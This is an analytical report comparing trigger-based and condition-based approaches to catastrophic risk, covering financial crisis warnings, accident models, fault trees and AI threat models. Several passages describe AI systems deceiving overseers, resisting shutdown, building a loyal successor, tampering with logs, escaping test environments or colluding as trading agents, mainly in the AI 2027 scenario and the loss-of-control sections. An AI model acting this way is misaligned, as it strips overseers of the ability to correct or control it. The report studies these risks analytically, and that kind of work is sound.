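| Business red zone | 45% | 40% |
| Household red zone | 37% | 48% |
| Either | 36% | 64% |
| Both at once | 79% | 16% |
| Either, with lower thresholds | 20% | 82% |

The most reliable warning, a simultaneous boom in both sectors, is based on only 19 yearly observations and misses most crises. The version with lower thresholds catches 41 of 50 crises, but four out of five of its warnings are false alarms. Seven of the nine crises it misses came soon after an earlier crisis, before debt and prices had time to boom again.

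These warnings are more often right than those of the Political Instability Task Force, partly because financial crises are more common than state breakdowns and a three-year window gives them longer to happen. But they are no better at predicting when a crisis will start. A country in the household red zone had a 14% chance of a crisis in the next year. At a constant 14% a year, the chance over three years would be 36%, almost the same as the 37% that Greenwood and colleagues found. The United States entered the household red zone in 2002 and stayed there until 2006, so a regulator who warned of a crisis in 2002 would have looked wrong for about five years.

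A country's own condition did not always explain its risk. Germany was nowhere near the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it. When Greenwood and colleagues included this global overheating, Germany's estimated chance of a crisis within three years rose to 37%, and it had one in 2008.

They also ask whether such uncertain warnings justify early action. Suppose a crisis costs 150% of a year's GDP, and forcing banks to hold more capital would reduce that cost by 30%. Suppose that doing so after a false alarm would cost 1% of GDP for two years. The best warning system would then catch about 68% of crises, and about 31% of its warnings would be followed by a crisis. Regulators should therefore accept about two false alarms for every correct warning.

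The assumed 30% is the weak point, because Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorous estimates of how much early action helps. They also find that economies grew more or less normally after false alarms, which they take as a hint that false alarms do little harm. But growth after a warning nobody acted on is little evidence of how much acting would have hurt the economy. The study provides strong evidence that some preconditions predict crises, but weaker evidence that regulators know how to change them.

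### The bank failures of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, was a test of the monitoring approach. About 94% of its deposits were above the government insurance limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to more than 4.5% within a year. At the end of 2022, its unrecognised losses were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its capital.

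On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion, less than 1% of its assets, by selling bonds and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that. Signature Bank failed the same week and First Republic on 1 May. As in 2007, the trigger was small compared with its effect. If the bank had found investors before announcing the loss, it might have avoided that week's run, but its bonds would still have been worth far less than it had paid for them.

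The Federal Reserve was tracking the right condition. Uninsured deposits were a primary driver of the turmoil, according to MNI's *Fed Sees 'Notable' Vulnerabilities In Financial Sector*. The Federal Reserve reports that banks' reliance on them peaked in 2022 and early 2023, just when these banks were heading for failure. A warning based on credit booms would probably have missed the problem, because the bonds were safe apart from their sensitivity to interest rates.

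Measuring the condition did not prevent the failures. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable Silicon Valley Bank was becoming as it grew, and that when they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. The countercyclical buffer could have added protection, but the Federal Reserve had kept it at zero since 2016, when it adopted its policy for using the buffer.

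The failures did not lead to another crisis like the one in 2008. Banks in general had more capital than they had then, which supports the case for the reforms. But the government also guaranteed every deposit at the first two banks, and the Federal Reserve offered emergency loans to the rest. Since all this happened within days, nobody can say whether the stronger banking system would have survived without the rescue.

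### AI as a vulnerability in finance

Financial regulators have applied the same approach to AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's committee set out four concerns: banks and insurers using AI for major decisions, traders using it in markets, many firms relying on a few suppliers, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, reported that October on how to monitor AI adoption and the vulnerabilities it brings. It found that most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring and lacked consistent data, particularly on which firms depended on which suppliers.

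By late 2026 the concerns had become more concrete. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that common AI technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together, and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The Bank's committee also considered what could happen when many agents at different institutions react to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). If they all sell the same asset for the same reason, ordinary bad news could cause a much larger fall in its price. One committee member, Jonathan Hall, has warned that trading agents might collude, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). In the euro area, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026)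 points to the heavy reliance of companies and public authorities on a small group of outside providers.

AI also creates a more familiar vulnerability, because companies are borrowing heavily to pay for it. Debt issued for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese news summary of the Federal Reserve's November report. Chip makers sometimes invest in their customers and guarantee the future value of the chips those customers use as loan collateral, so a fall in demand could hurt several firms at once.

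The same technology could also be the trigger. Market participants quoted in the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* (2026) thought doubts about the value of AI companies might set off a fall in risky assets. They considered a successful cyberattack the shock with the most severe potential consequences.

Regulators know much more about the debt than about the agents. Greenwood and colleagues could compare today's borrowing with dozens of earlier booms, but there is no comparable history of markets in which AI agents did much of the trading. The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms about their use of AI for the fourth time in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Such surveys can show that many banks use the same supplier, but not whether their systems would all make the same mistake at the same time.

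Existing buffers also protect against only some of these dangers. The committee kept the countercyclical buffer at 2% in autumn 2026, although it thought linked shocks had become more likely, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). Extra capital would help a bank survive a collapse in the value of AI companies, but would do little if its payment system had stopped because its only AI supplier was offline. The bank would then need a second supplier, or staff who could still do the work.

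### Mosquitoes and swamps

Accident investigators also shifted their attention from triggers to conditions, largely under the influence of the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error: models and management* (2000), he distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with a system, such as pilots, nurses and reactor operators. Latent conditions, such as understaffing, unreliable alarms and unworkable rules, come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and people who write procedures. They may do no harm for years until they combine with an active failure.

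Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes. Swatting them one at a time doesn't stop more from coming, so it is better to drain the swamps where they breed. He also pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes in every slice briefly line up. His practical argument resembles the Federal Reserve's. A hospital can find out in advance that its nurses are tired, even if it can't easily foresee what mistake a tired nurse will make.

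The sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* shows why this was persuasive. It left Zeebrugge in Belgium on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open, and 193 people died when it capsized. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. But the official inquiry found that the company's ships had gone to sea with open doors at least five times before, and that on one of those occasions the crewman responsible had also fallen asleep. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and managers had dismissed another captain's request for a warning light. The company fitted the lights within days of the disaster.

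A warning light would have caught the error whoever made it, whereas dismissing the sleeping crewman would have left every other ship exposed to the same mistake. Reason's approach works best in cases like this, where the mistake is common and easy to repeat and the condition can be changed with something as cheap as a light.

Investigators can trace causes much further back. They can ask why the crew was in a hurry and why managers ignored the captains, and perhaps find that competition between ferry companies was too fierce or the government's safety rules were too weak. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, Valery Legasov, a senior member of the Soviet investigation, blamed years of bad management of the country's whole economy, which also ran all the other Soviet reactors.

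Reason came to think that this search had gone too far. He asked in the title of a 1999 chapter whether investigators were "casting the net too widely", and returned to the problem in a 2006 report for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. He argued that remote factors are usually beyond the control of the people running the system, and that organisations that have accidents share them with organisations that don't. They therefore fail two of the five tests for a target, control and specificity. A more thorough inquiry will find more of them, but this doesn't make them more important.

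Other specialists, including Mark Young and Steven Shorrock, complained that the model encouraged investigators to look for a management failure even when a pilot's or driver's mistake explained most of the accident. An investigator who starts from a wreck also has the same hindsight problem as a historian of revolutions.

Reason's objection doesn't settle how far back to look. Even a condition as practical as the lack of warning lights was shared by the *Herald*'s sister ships, which did not capsize. The light was a better target than competition between ferry companies mainly because a manager could fit one. Investigators of a single disaster rarely count how often a condition occurs in organisations without accidents, whereas Greenwood and colleagues had about 1,200 yearly observations in which no crisis began.

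### What AI lacks

Conditions have been the most useful targets where people could measure them, an authority could order changes, and a long record showed which conditions mattered. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows that the authority also has to be willing to act on what it knows.

Regulators can measure some AI-related conditions, such as how many banks depend on one supplier and how much AI companies borrow. Other conditions, such as how far a ministry has lost the ability to work without AI, have no agreed measure. Even a standard measure can mislead. Bernanke notes that capital at the largest US banks rose slightly relative to assets between 2001 and 2006, which suggested growing safety, but the quality of that capital was declining and much of it could not absorb losses when the crisis came.

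A financial regulator can make a bank hold more capital or find a second supplier. Since 2025, British regulators have also been able to supervise outside suppliers directly, once the Treasury has designated them as critical to the financial system. But no authority has such powers over all the hospitals, power companies and government departments that rely on the same AI model. American finance had a similar gap before 2008.

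AI most lacks a record of past events. Greenwood and colleagues needed 50 financial crises to discover that debt and asset prices together are much more informative than debt alone. There has been no AI catastrophe on the scale Chin describes, so nobody can test which combination of conditions comes before one. Accident investigators partly solve this problem by studying near misses, such as the five earlier voyages with open doors. This works if the small failures have the same causes as the large ones. That was true of the open doors, but an AI model that gives a customer wrong advice may have little in common with one that helps somebody release a virus.

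## Which AI threat models depend on a discrete event?

Nuclear engineers also once had to estimate the risk of a disaster without a record of past ones. In the early 1970s, commercial reactors were too new for anyone to count how often they melted down, so engineers broke a meltdown into smaller failures whose likelihood they could estimate, such as a pump losing power. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the 1975 US Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of diagrams called fault trees and event trees for this purpose.

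A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works back through the failures that could produce it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and an OR gate joins failures when any one is enough. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a burst cooling pipe, and works forward, branching at each safeguard according to whether it succeeds or fails.

### A small example

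Suppose the top event is a terrorist group releasing a dangerous virus it made with an AI system's help. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Step in the fault tree | Invented chance |
|---|---|
| A group tries in a given year | 10% |
| It gets past the safeguards on a company's AI model | 10% |
| It gets the same help from a model whose weights are public | 20% |
| It makes a working virus with that help | 5% |
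| Police fail to stop it before the release | 50% |

The group needs only one source of help, so the two AI models meet at an OR gate. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. AND gates join everything else, so the chance of a release in a given year is

0.10 × 0.28 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.0007.

In engineering, a minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the top event. This tree has two, one for each source of help, and they correspond to the bracketed terms in Mackie's formula for the forest fire.

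An event tree can take over from the release. Suppose health authorities have a 60% chance of noticing the outbreak early. Hospitals then have a 90% chance of containing it, but only a 30% chance if the authorities notice late. The chance that a release becomes a catastrophe is

(0.6 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.34.

This is the conversion probability. Multiplying it by the chance of a release gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 4,200.

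The model includes all the preconditions, but only as fixed numbers. The 20% depends on the public model weights, and the 90% and 30% depend on the hospitals' spare beds. If the health ministry spent the next ten years closing wards and losing staff, the chance of noticing an outbreak early might fall to 30%, and the chance of containing it might fall to 70% if it was noticed early and 10% if it wasn't. The conversion probability would then be 72%, more than twice as high, but the diagram would look the same, so anyone still using the original tree would miss the change.

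### A single decisive event

The best-known AI threat models depend on a discrete event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls them decisive, because the catastrophe comes through an abrupt, large-scale event, and contrasts them with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up first. In the usual decisive scenario, a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, causes the event.

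The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have reason to harm people, even though it does not hate them, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms it could use. The argument rests on the claims that an AI system could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and stay switched on. Neither claim implies that the harm would be sudden. That requires a further assumption, such as that the AI would hide its aims until it was strong enough to win.

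Toby Ord treats an existential catastrophe as, by definition, "the decisive moment of human history". This is reasonable, since humanity either still has its long-term potential or has lost it. But recovery could become impossible at the end of a long decline, and people might not notice when it does. Ord's definition therefore implies a point of no return, but not necessarily a trigger.

The other common decisive story is a mass-casualty attack by a person using AI. Chin classes this as a linear risk, in which one step leads directly to the next, and recommends traditional risk-management techniques for such risks. A fault tree suits it well because a deliberate epidemic cannot start without a release. It is less clear that such an attack could end humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that for extinction to follow, the harm must also spread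 worldwide, attempts to stop it must fail, and survivors must be unable to recover. Each step needs its own argument and evidence.

Blocking the trigger also achieves more in the virus scenario than in the superintelligence scenario. If police arrest the group before it releases the virus, they prevent that attack, and another group would have to start again. A superintelligence whose first plan was blocked could wait for a better opportunity, so another trigger could replace the first. It would be more useful to target an earlier event, such as a company's decision to build the system or keep it running.

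### A vote in autumn 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, has just such a decision as its turning point. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month. By autumn 2027, AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research, and the staff find signs that the newest one, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

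The story then has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down, establishes that Agent-4 is misaligned, and shuts it down.

The AI would kill people years after the committee's vote. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, says a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. So even a scenario with a decisive vote has a precondition that takes years to develop. If people had kept power stations and chip factories dependent on human workers, the AI would have had a reason to wait, whichever way the committee had voted.

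AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the branch point of the group's earlier scenario. OpenBrain now has two rivals only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists the shutdown. This weakens the idea that the committee's vote is decisive. If Agent-4 can resist, the committee meets too late, and the last chance to act safely was whichever earlier decision gave Agent-4 so much of the company's work.

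The group has also revised its dates. Before publication, Kokotajlo's median estimate for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, had already moved from 2027 to 2028. Another milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for it moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later that year, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague estimated in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They also listed failed predictions, including one that China would by then have merged its main AI projects.

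Few threat models have faced a check this specific. The scenario has done fairly well, but the check covers only the early part of the story. Progress in coding is not evidence that a system like Agent-4 would be misaligned, or that a committee would vote to keep it. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of being right about all of them. Lifland acknowledges in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that a vaguer story would be more likely to come true, but thinks working out specific hypotheses in detail is still valuable.

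Another co-author, Thomas Larsen, now argues for changing the conditions surrounding such a decision. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the most dangerous stage of AI development over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

### Four chances to avert catastrophe

A threat model can also start from the ways in which people might survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four.

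| Survival story | What saves humanity |
|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make it so |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable the systems that would |

They treat the stories as layers of Swiss cheese, as in James Reason's model of accidents, so AI destroys humanity only if all four layers fail. They multiply the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed, and so on. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance gets about 66%, and an optimist who gives each 90% gets one in 10,000.

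The spread is too wide to determine the size of the risk with this model. But the model does show that an optimist who rated all four layers equally would have to give each one more than a 68% chance of working to bring the total risk below 1%.

Most of these layers are standing conditions rather than events. A scientific barrier is one example, and Cappelen and colleagues want oversight to work for thousands of years. Oversight with a 0.1% chance of failing each year would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

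The ban story is the most likely to depend on a discrete event, because a frightening accident might lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. They conclude that preventing accidents can have a hidden downside, and that safety researchers should also prepare to use any accident to build support for a ban. They do not claim that people should let any particular accident happen.

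The example works only if losing the city would have produced a lasting ban. The paper concedes that no past accident has held back a technology for a thousand years. It also suggests that a near-accident might be enough to persuade people, in which case stopping the attack in 2030 could have served as the warning.

Considering each layer separately can obscure a precondition that affects several of them. Competition between AI developers makes a ban harder to agree on, and it may also leave companies less time for alignment and oversight. If easing this competition raised the chance of success in each of those three layers from 50% to 60%, the total risk would fall from 6.25% to 3.2%. Improving oversight alone by the same amount would reduce it only to 5%.

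### Why people build models around events

A threat model made of separate steps lets researchers test some of them before any catastrophe happens. For example, they can give novices access to an AI model, set them a hacking task and measure how much the access improves their performance. The result supports or undermines one number in the tree. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation and think researchers have used it too little.

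Different organisations can also be responsible for different steps. In the virus example, the AI company is responsible for its safeguards, the police for finding the group and the health ministry for the hospitals. A company can commit in advance to act when a test shows that its model has reached a capability threshold, but it is hard to say who should act when society in general becomes more fragile.

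Probabilities then let analysts compare steps. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that Malcolm Murray and others at the research group SaferAI developed for cyberattacks. It estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. If AI raised the number of attackers, their rate of attack, their overall success rate and the damage per successful attack by a fifth each, the expected damage would roughly double. Cyberattacks suit this method because security researchers already have a standard catalogue of attack steps and many past incidents to draw on.

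### What the trees get wrong

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who were much less confident about other kinds of catastrophe. People disagree about both the probabilities and which steps belong in the scenario. Because there is no past catastrophe to check against, most work on catastrophic AI risk still consists of scenarios without probabilities. Jackson and colleagues say this makes the work hard to use for choosing between safeguards.

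Two analysts could agree on every number they share and still give opposite advice because they disagree about which steps to include. In the virus example, suppose the AI company halves the chance that a terrorist gets past its safeguards, from 10% to 5%. If the tree leaves out models with public weights, this halves the risk. If the tree includes them, the risk falls by only 14%, because the terrorist can use one of those models instead.

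Most current models also treat their numbers as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the next. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be weak or strong, and each of two steps has a 1% chance of success if it is weak and a 19% chance if it is strong. The average for each step is 10%, so multiplying the averages gives 1%, but the chance that both steps succeed is actually 1.8%. Modelling such links properly takes a lot of work, since five numbers have ten possible pairs and ten numbers have 45.

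A tree also covers only the routes that somebody thought to include, so its total may be a lower bound on the real risk. Most trees describe a single point in time, but attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

The workshop's main remedy was to build several models and compare them. Even if the models give different estimates of the total risk, they may all rank one safeguard above another. Comparing models would help with the virus example if most plausible trees included public weights, but models that share a mistake will also produce the same ranking.

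### Hazards without a trigger

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that does not need an initiating event. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss in the worst plausible environment. In a forest, the hazard would be dry wood where sparks can reach it. The analyst assumes that a spark will come, instead of estimating how often lightning strikes, and asks how to keep the forest out of that state.

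Analysts using STPA therefore concentrate on preconditions and assume the trigger will occur. This can waste effort when the trigger is rare and easy to block, as the archduke's drive through Sarajevo may have been.

An analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then maps who controls what and what feedback they receive. The analyst next looks for control actions that would be unsafe, including the right action at the wrong time, and works out how each could happen. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that an AI system can behave exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard.

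In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a typical AI company that uses an AI agent to write its own software. They chose STPA over fault and event trees partly because those methods assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. One of the eight hazards they list is that the company's safeguards do not match what its AI model can do.

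In one scenario, the safety team shuts the agent down only after it has done the damage, even though nobody has made an obvious mistake. The team may have recognised the danger at once but had to wait for company approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue. The remedy is to shorten this delay, which a threat model could easily omit if it covers only whether the shutdown command works.

The mismatch can arise overnight if the company installs a more capable model while its monitoring is still set up for the old one. It can also develop over months, as staff grant exceptions to the rules, switch off alerts that have never caught anything, and review more and more AI-written code with the same number of people. Each change may be reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards. In a fault tree, several failure probabilities that are normally treated as fixed would rise together.

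This view still allows for sudden events. *Engineering a Safer World* (an essay named after Leveson's book), written by someone who modelled these risks at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes loss of control as a series of breaches that make further breaches easier. A breach might be an agent escaping its test environment or a legislature passing a law that weakens oversight. According to the essay, AI is unusual because it can act on the people and institutions that are supposed to control it, for instance by tampering with logs or influencing politicians.

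STPA does not provide the probabilities that make trees useful for setting priorities. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards because they worked from public documents and had no data on how often failures occur. They have not confirmed that any of the hazards exists in a real company, and they accept that other analysts would have listed different ones. The technique they used to study gradual drift also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards, so it does not cover a system like Agent-4.

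## Which AI threat models depend on accumulating conditions?

Engineers sometimes disable a safeguard without meaning any harm. In early 2018, a self-driving car Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Uber's engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

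Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use the crash to argue that the usual classification of AI risks leaves too much out. Most analysts at the time distinguished misuse, where somebody uses AI to do harm, from accidents, where an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that these categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. They propose adding a structural perspective, which examines how AI changes the situations in which people make decisions, and how those situations affect what people do with AI.

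As well as competition making an AI system more dangerous, as in the Uber crash, AI can make competition between countries more dangerous. If AI allowed one country to track another's hidden missile submarines, the second country might fire its missiles early in a crisis for fear of losing them. AI would then have made nuclear war more likely even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this with the railways of 1914, whose tight timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The railways worked as designed and nobody misused them, though historians still dispute how much they contributed to the war.

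Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest that, after an avalanche, asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. They reason that changing one person's behaviour would often hardly alter the risk, because other people are under the same pressure. This is the argument from interchangeable triggers again, and it needs the same check in each case.

### A perspective or a category?

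Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone warn in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that "structural" describes a way of looking at any risk, not a separate group of risks. The Uber crash, for example, involved both bad incentives and some incompetence. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask what share of AI's existential risk is structural. The computer scientist David Krueger nevertheless says in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* that the large majority of it is structural, as with climate change. His claim makes more sense as a prediction that changing people's incentives would reduce the risk more than correcting any single person or system, which is roughly the form Clarke and Whittlestone recommend for such claims.

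Research on other existential risks was moving in a similar direction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes a growing body of work that attributes such risks to interactions among many mundane weaknesses in society rather than to single events. AI companies have been slower to act on the idea. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. The company calls structural risks a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own approach, but its strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

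Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, which he revised in 2025, sorts structural risks by where the chain of causes begins.

| Kilian's class | Where the chain begins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent structural causes | Existing incentives and habits | A company in a race releases a model before testing it properly |
| Antecedent AI system causes | Something an AI system does or makes possible | Recommendation algorithms push users towards more extreme content |
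| Deleterious feedback loops | No clear starting point, since each change prompts the next | US limits on chip exports speed up China's own chip-making and deepen distrust |

Kilian admits that this is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, because most of the chains loop back on themselves. He gives feedback loops their own class because they can turn a manageable problem into one that keeps growing. For example, intelligence analysts have far more data than they can read, so they have good reason to let an AI system choose what they read. The system then learns partly from their reports. Over several years, it could narrow the range of dangers they consider until nobody could easily tell whether the government or the system was setting priorities.

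Kilian's classes are less useful for deciding whether a risk needs a trigger. He puts a terrorist's use of AI to design a biological weapon in the same class as recommendation algorithms. The weapon does nothing until somebody releases it, whereas the algorithms affect public opinion without a single triggering event. His evidence is also uneven. For the political effects of recommendation algorithms, he relies partly on widely held beliefs.

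### The perfect storm of 2040

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, existential risk from AI comes from a series of smaller disruptions that together weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. This pathway differs from the decisive one in three ways.

| | Decisive pathway | Accumulative pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
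| Spread | Rapidly into almost every part of society | Along particular routes, such as through finance or the media |
| Development | Fast and in one direction | Slow, as disruptions add to one another and resilience falls |

Her main illustration is a "perfect storm" in 2040. By then AI assistants and connected household devices are everywhere. Fabricated videos and news have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals break into homes through connected refrigerators and mirrors. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese one. None of these problems would end civilisation by itself.

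Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. AI errors that used to be minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. After years of fabricated news, people are too divided to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

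This is a powder-keg explanation, because the catastrophe requires both the weakened society and the attack. Kasirzadeh rejects the idea that the catastrophe must be a single decisive event, but her account still includes a trigger. That trigger also arises from the preconditions, since she describes the attack as the culmination of years of worsening cyber threats. It is more like Levy's account of 1914, in which the generals' fears made them look for a pretext, than like an unrelated trigger such as lightning.

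Her argument depends on how the disruptions combine. Suppose a large cyberattack has a 2% chance of causing collapse in a healthy society, and each of five problems raises that chance by half. A regulator who studied one problem alone would find that it raised the chance from 2% to 3%, and might reasonably ignore it. All five together would raise it to 7% if their effects added up, or to about 15% if they multiplied. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether the real effects would multiply, add up or partly cancel out.

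The scenario is not a very good test of the hypothesis, because its trigger is so large. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could be enough once society is fragile, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster in any year. To show that the accumulated problems matter, she would have to argue that a healthier world would have survived the same attack, since otherwise the attack alone would explain the catastrophe.

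### Could people recover, and could they see it coming?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, and cites how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that a crisis can spread far, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Connections can also help with recovery, because regions that still have power can send engineers and food to those that don't.

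The objection is therefore strong against the claim that an accumulative collapse would be existential, but much weaker against what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative catastrophic risk, which does not require the collapse to be irreversible. A collapse that killed several million people would be a catastrophe by Chin's standard even if the survivors rebuilt within thirty years.

Kasirzadeh also discusses the objection that nobody could track so many small effects. She thinks the model's complexity is an advantage because it is more realistic than a story about a paperclip-making machine, and she calls for monitoring of critical thresholds and early warning signs. But a realistic model can still be impossible to use. She does not say where the thresholds lie, and she acknowledges that researchers have yet to build and validate models of how the feedback works. Until they do, someone watching the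 five problems get worse would not know whether collapse was two years away or fifty.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh replied to Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories by comparing accumulative risk, which she calls aggregative, to a financial crisis. No single powerful bank sets out to cause such a crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but for a long time a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties gave regulators no reason to tighten the rules.

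This weakens the hope that a frightening accident will lead people to ban dangerous AI in time. Vredenburgh finds that hope more plausible for decisive risks. In an accumulative case, society may absorb every shock until it is close to the tipping point, so the first accident that frightens people could come too late. She recommends testing the resilience of the whole system instead of waiting for failures, just as central banks calculate how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

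She also finds a gap in the four-layer model of survival, which treats humanity as safe once scientific barriers have stopped AI's progress. Accumulative risk comes from the widespread use of AI in connected institutions, and that use could continue after progress stops. If there were a 5% chance of accumulative collapse even when at least one layer held, the 6.25% risk in the earlier example would rise to about 10.9%.

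Caution may also never seem necessary for any single decision. Vredenburgh discusses the precautionary principle, which, roughly, forbids choices that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Suppose a government bans any AI system that adds more than 1% to the risk of catastrophe, and each new system adds only 0.01%. The government would approve all of them, but after a thousand approvals the total risk would be about 9.5%. To prevent this, it would have to judge the whole series at once, and the principle doesn't specify how many decisions to consider together.

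### A catastrophe without a trigger

Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which presents the best-known threat model that needs no triggering event. The paper starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, and gives two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy, and the systems can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

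For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, so most production is done by people and for people. If AI systems could do the same work better and more cheaply, firms that kept their human staff would lose business to firms that switched to AI. Employers also owe their workers a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but owe an AI system none of these. Once students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which increases the need for AI.

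People might lose influence over the economy while becoming richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of spending that people control falls from nearly all to a fifth. People would have twice as much money, but the other four-fifths of the economy would no longer respond to what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If AI-run firms then bid up the prices of land, energy and food fourfold, people could afford only half as much of these as they could at the start. Absolute disempowerment, in the researchers' terms, would mean that people struggled to meet their basic needs even though the economy was very wealthy.

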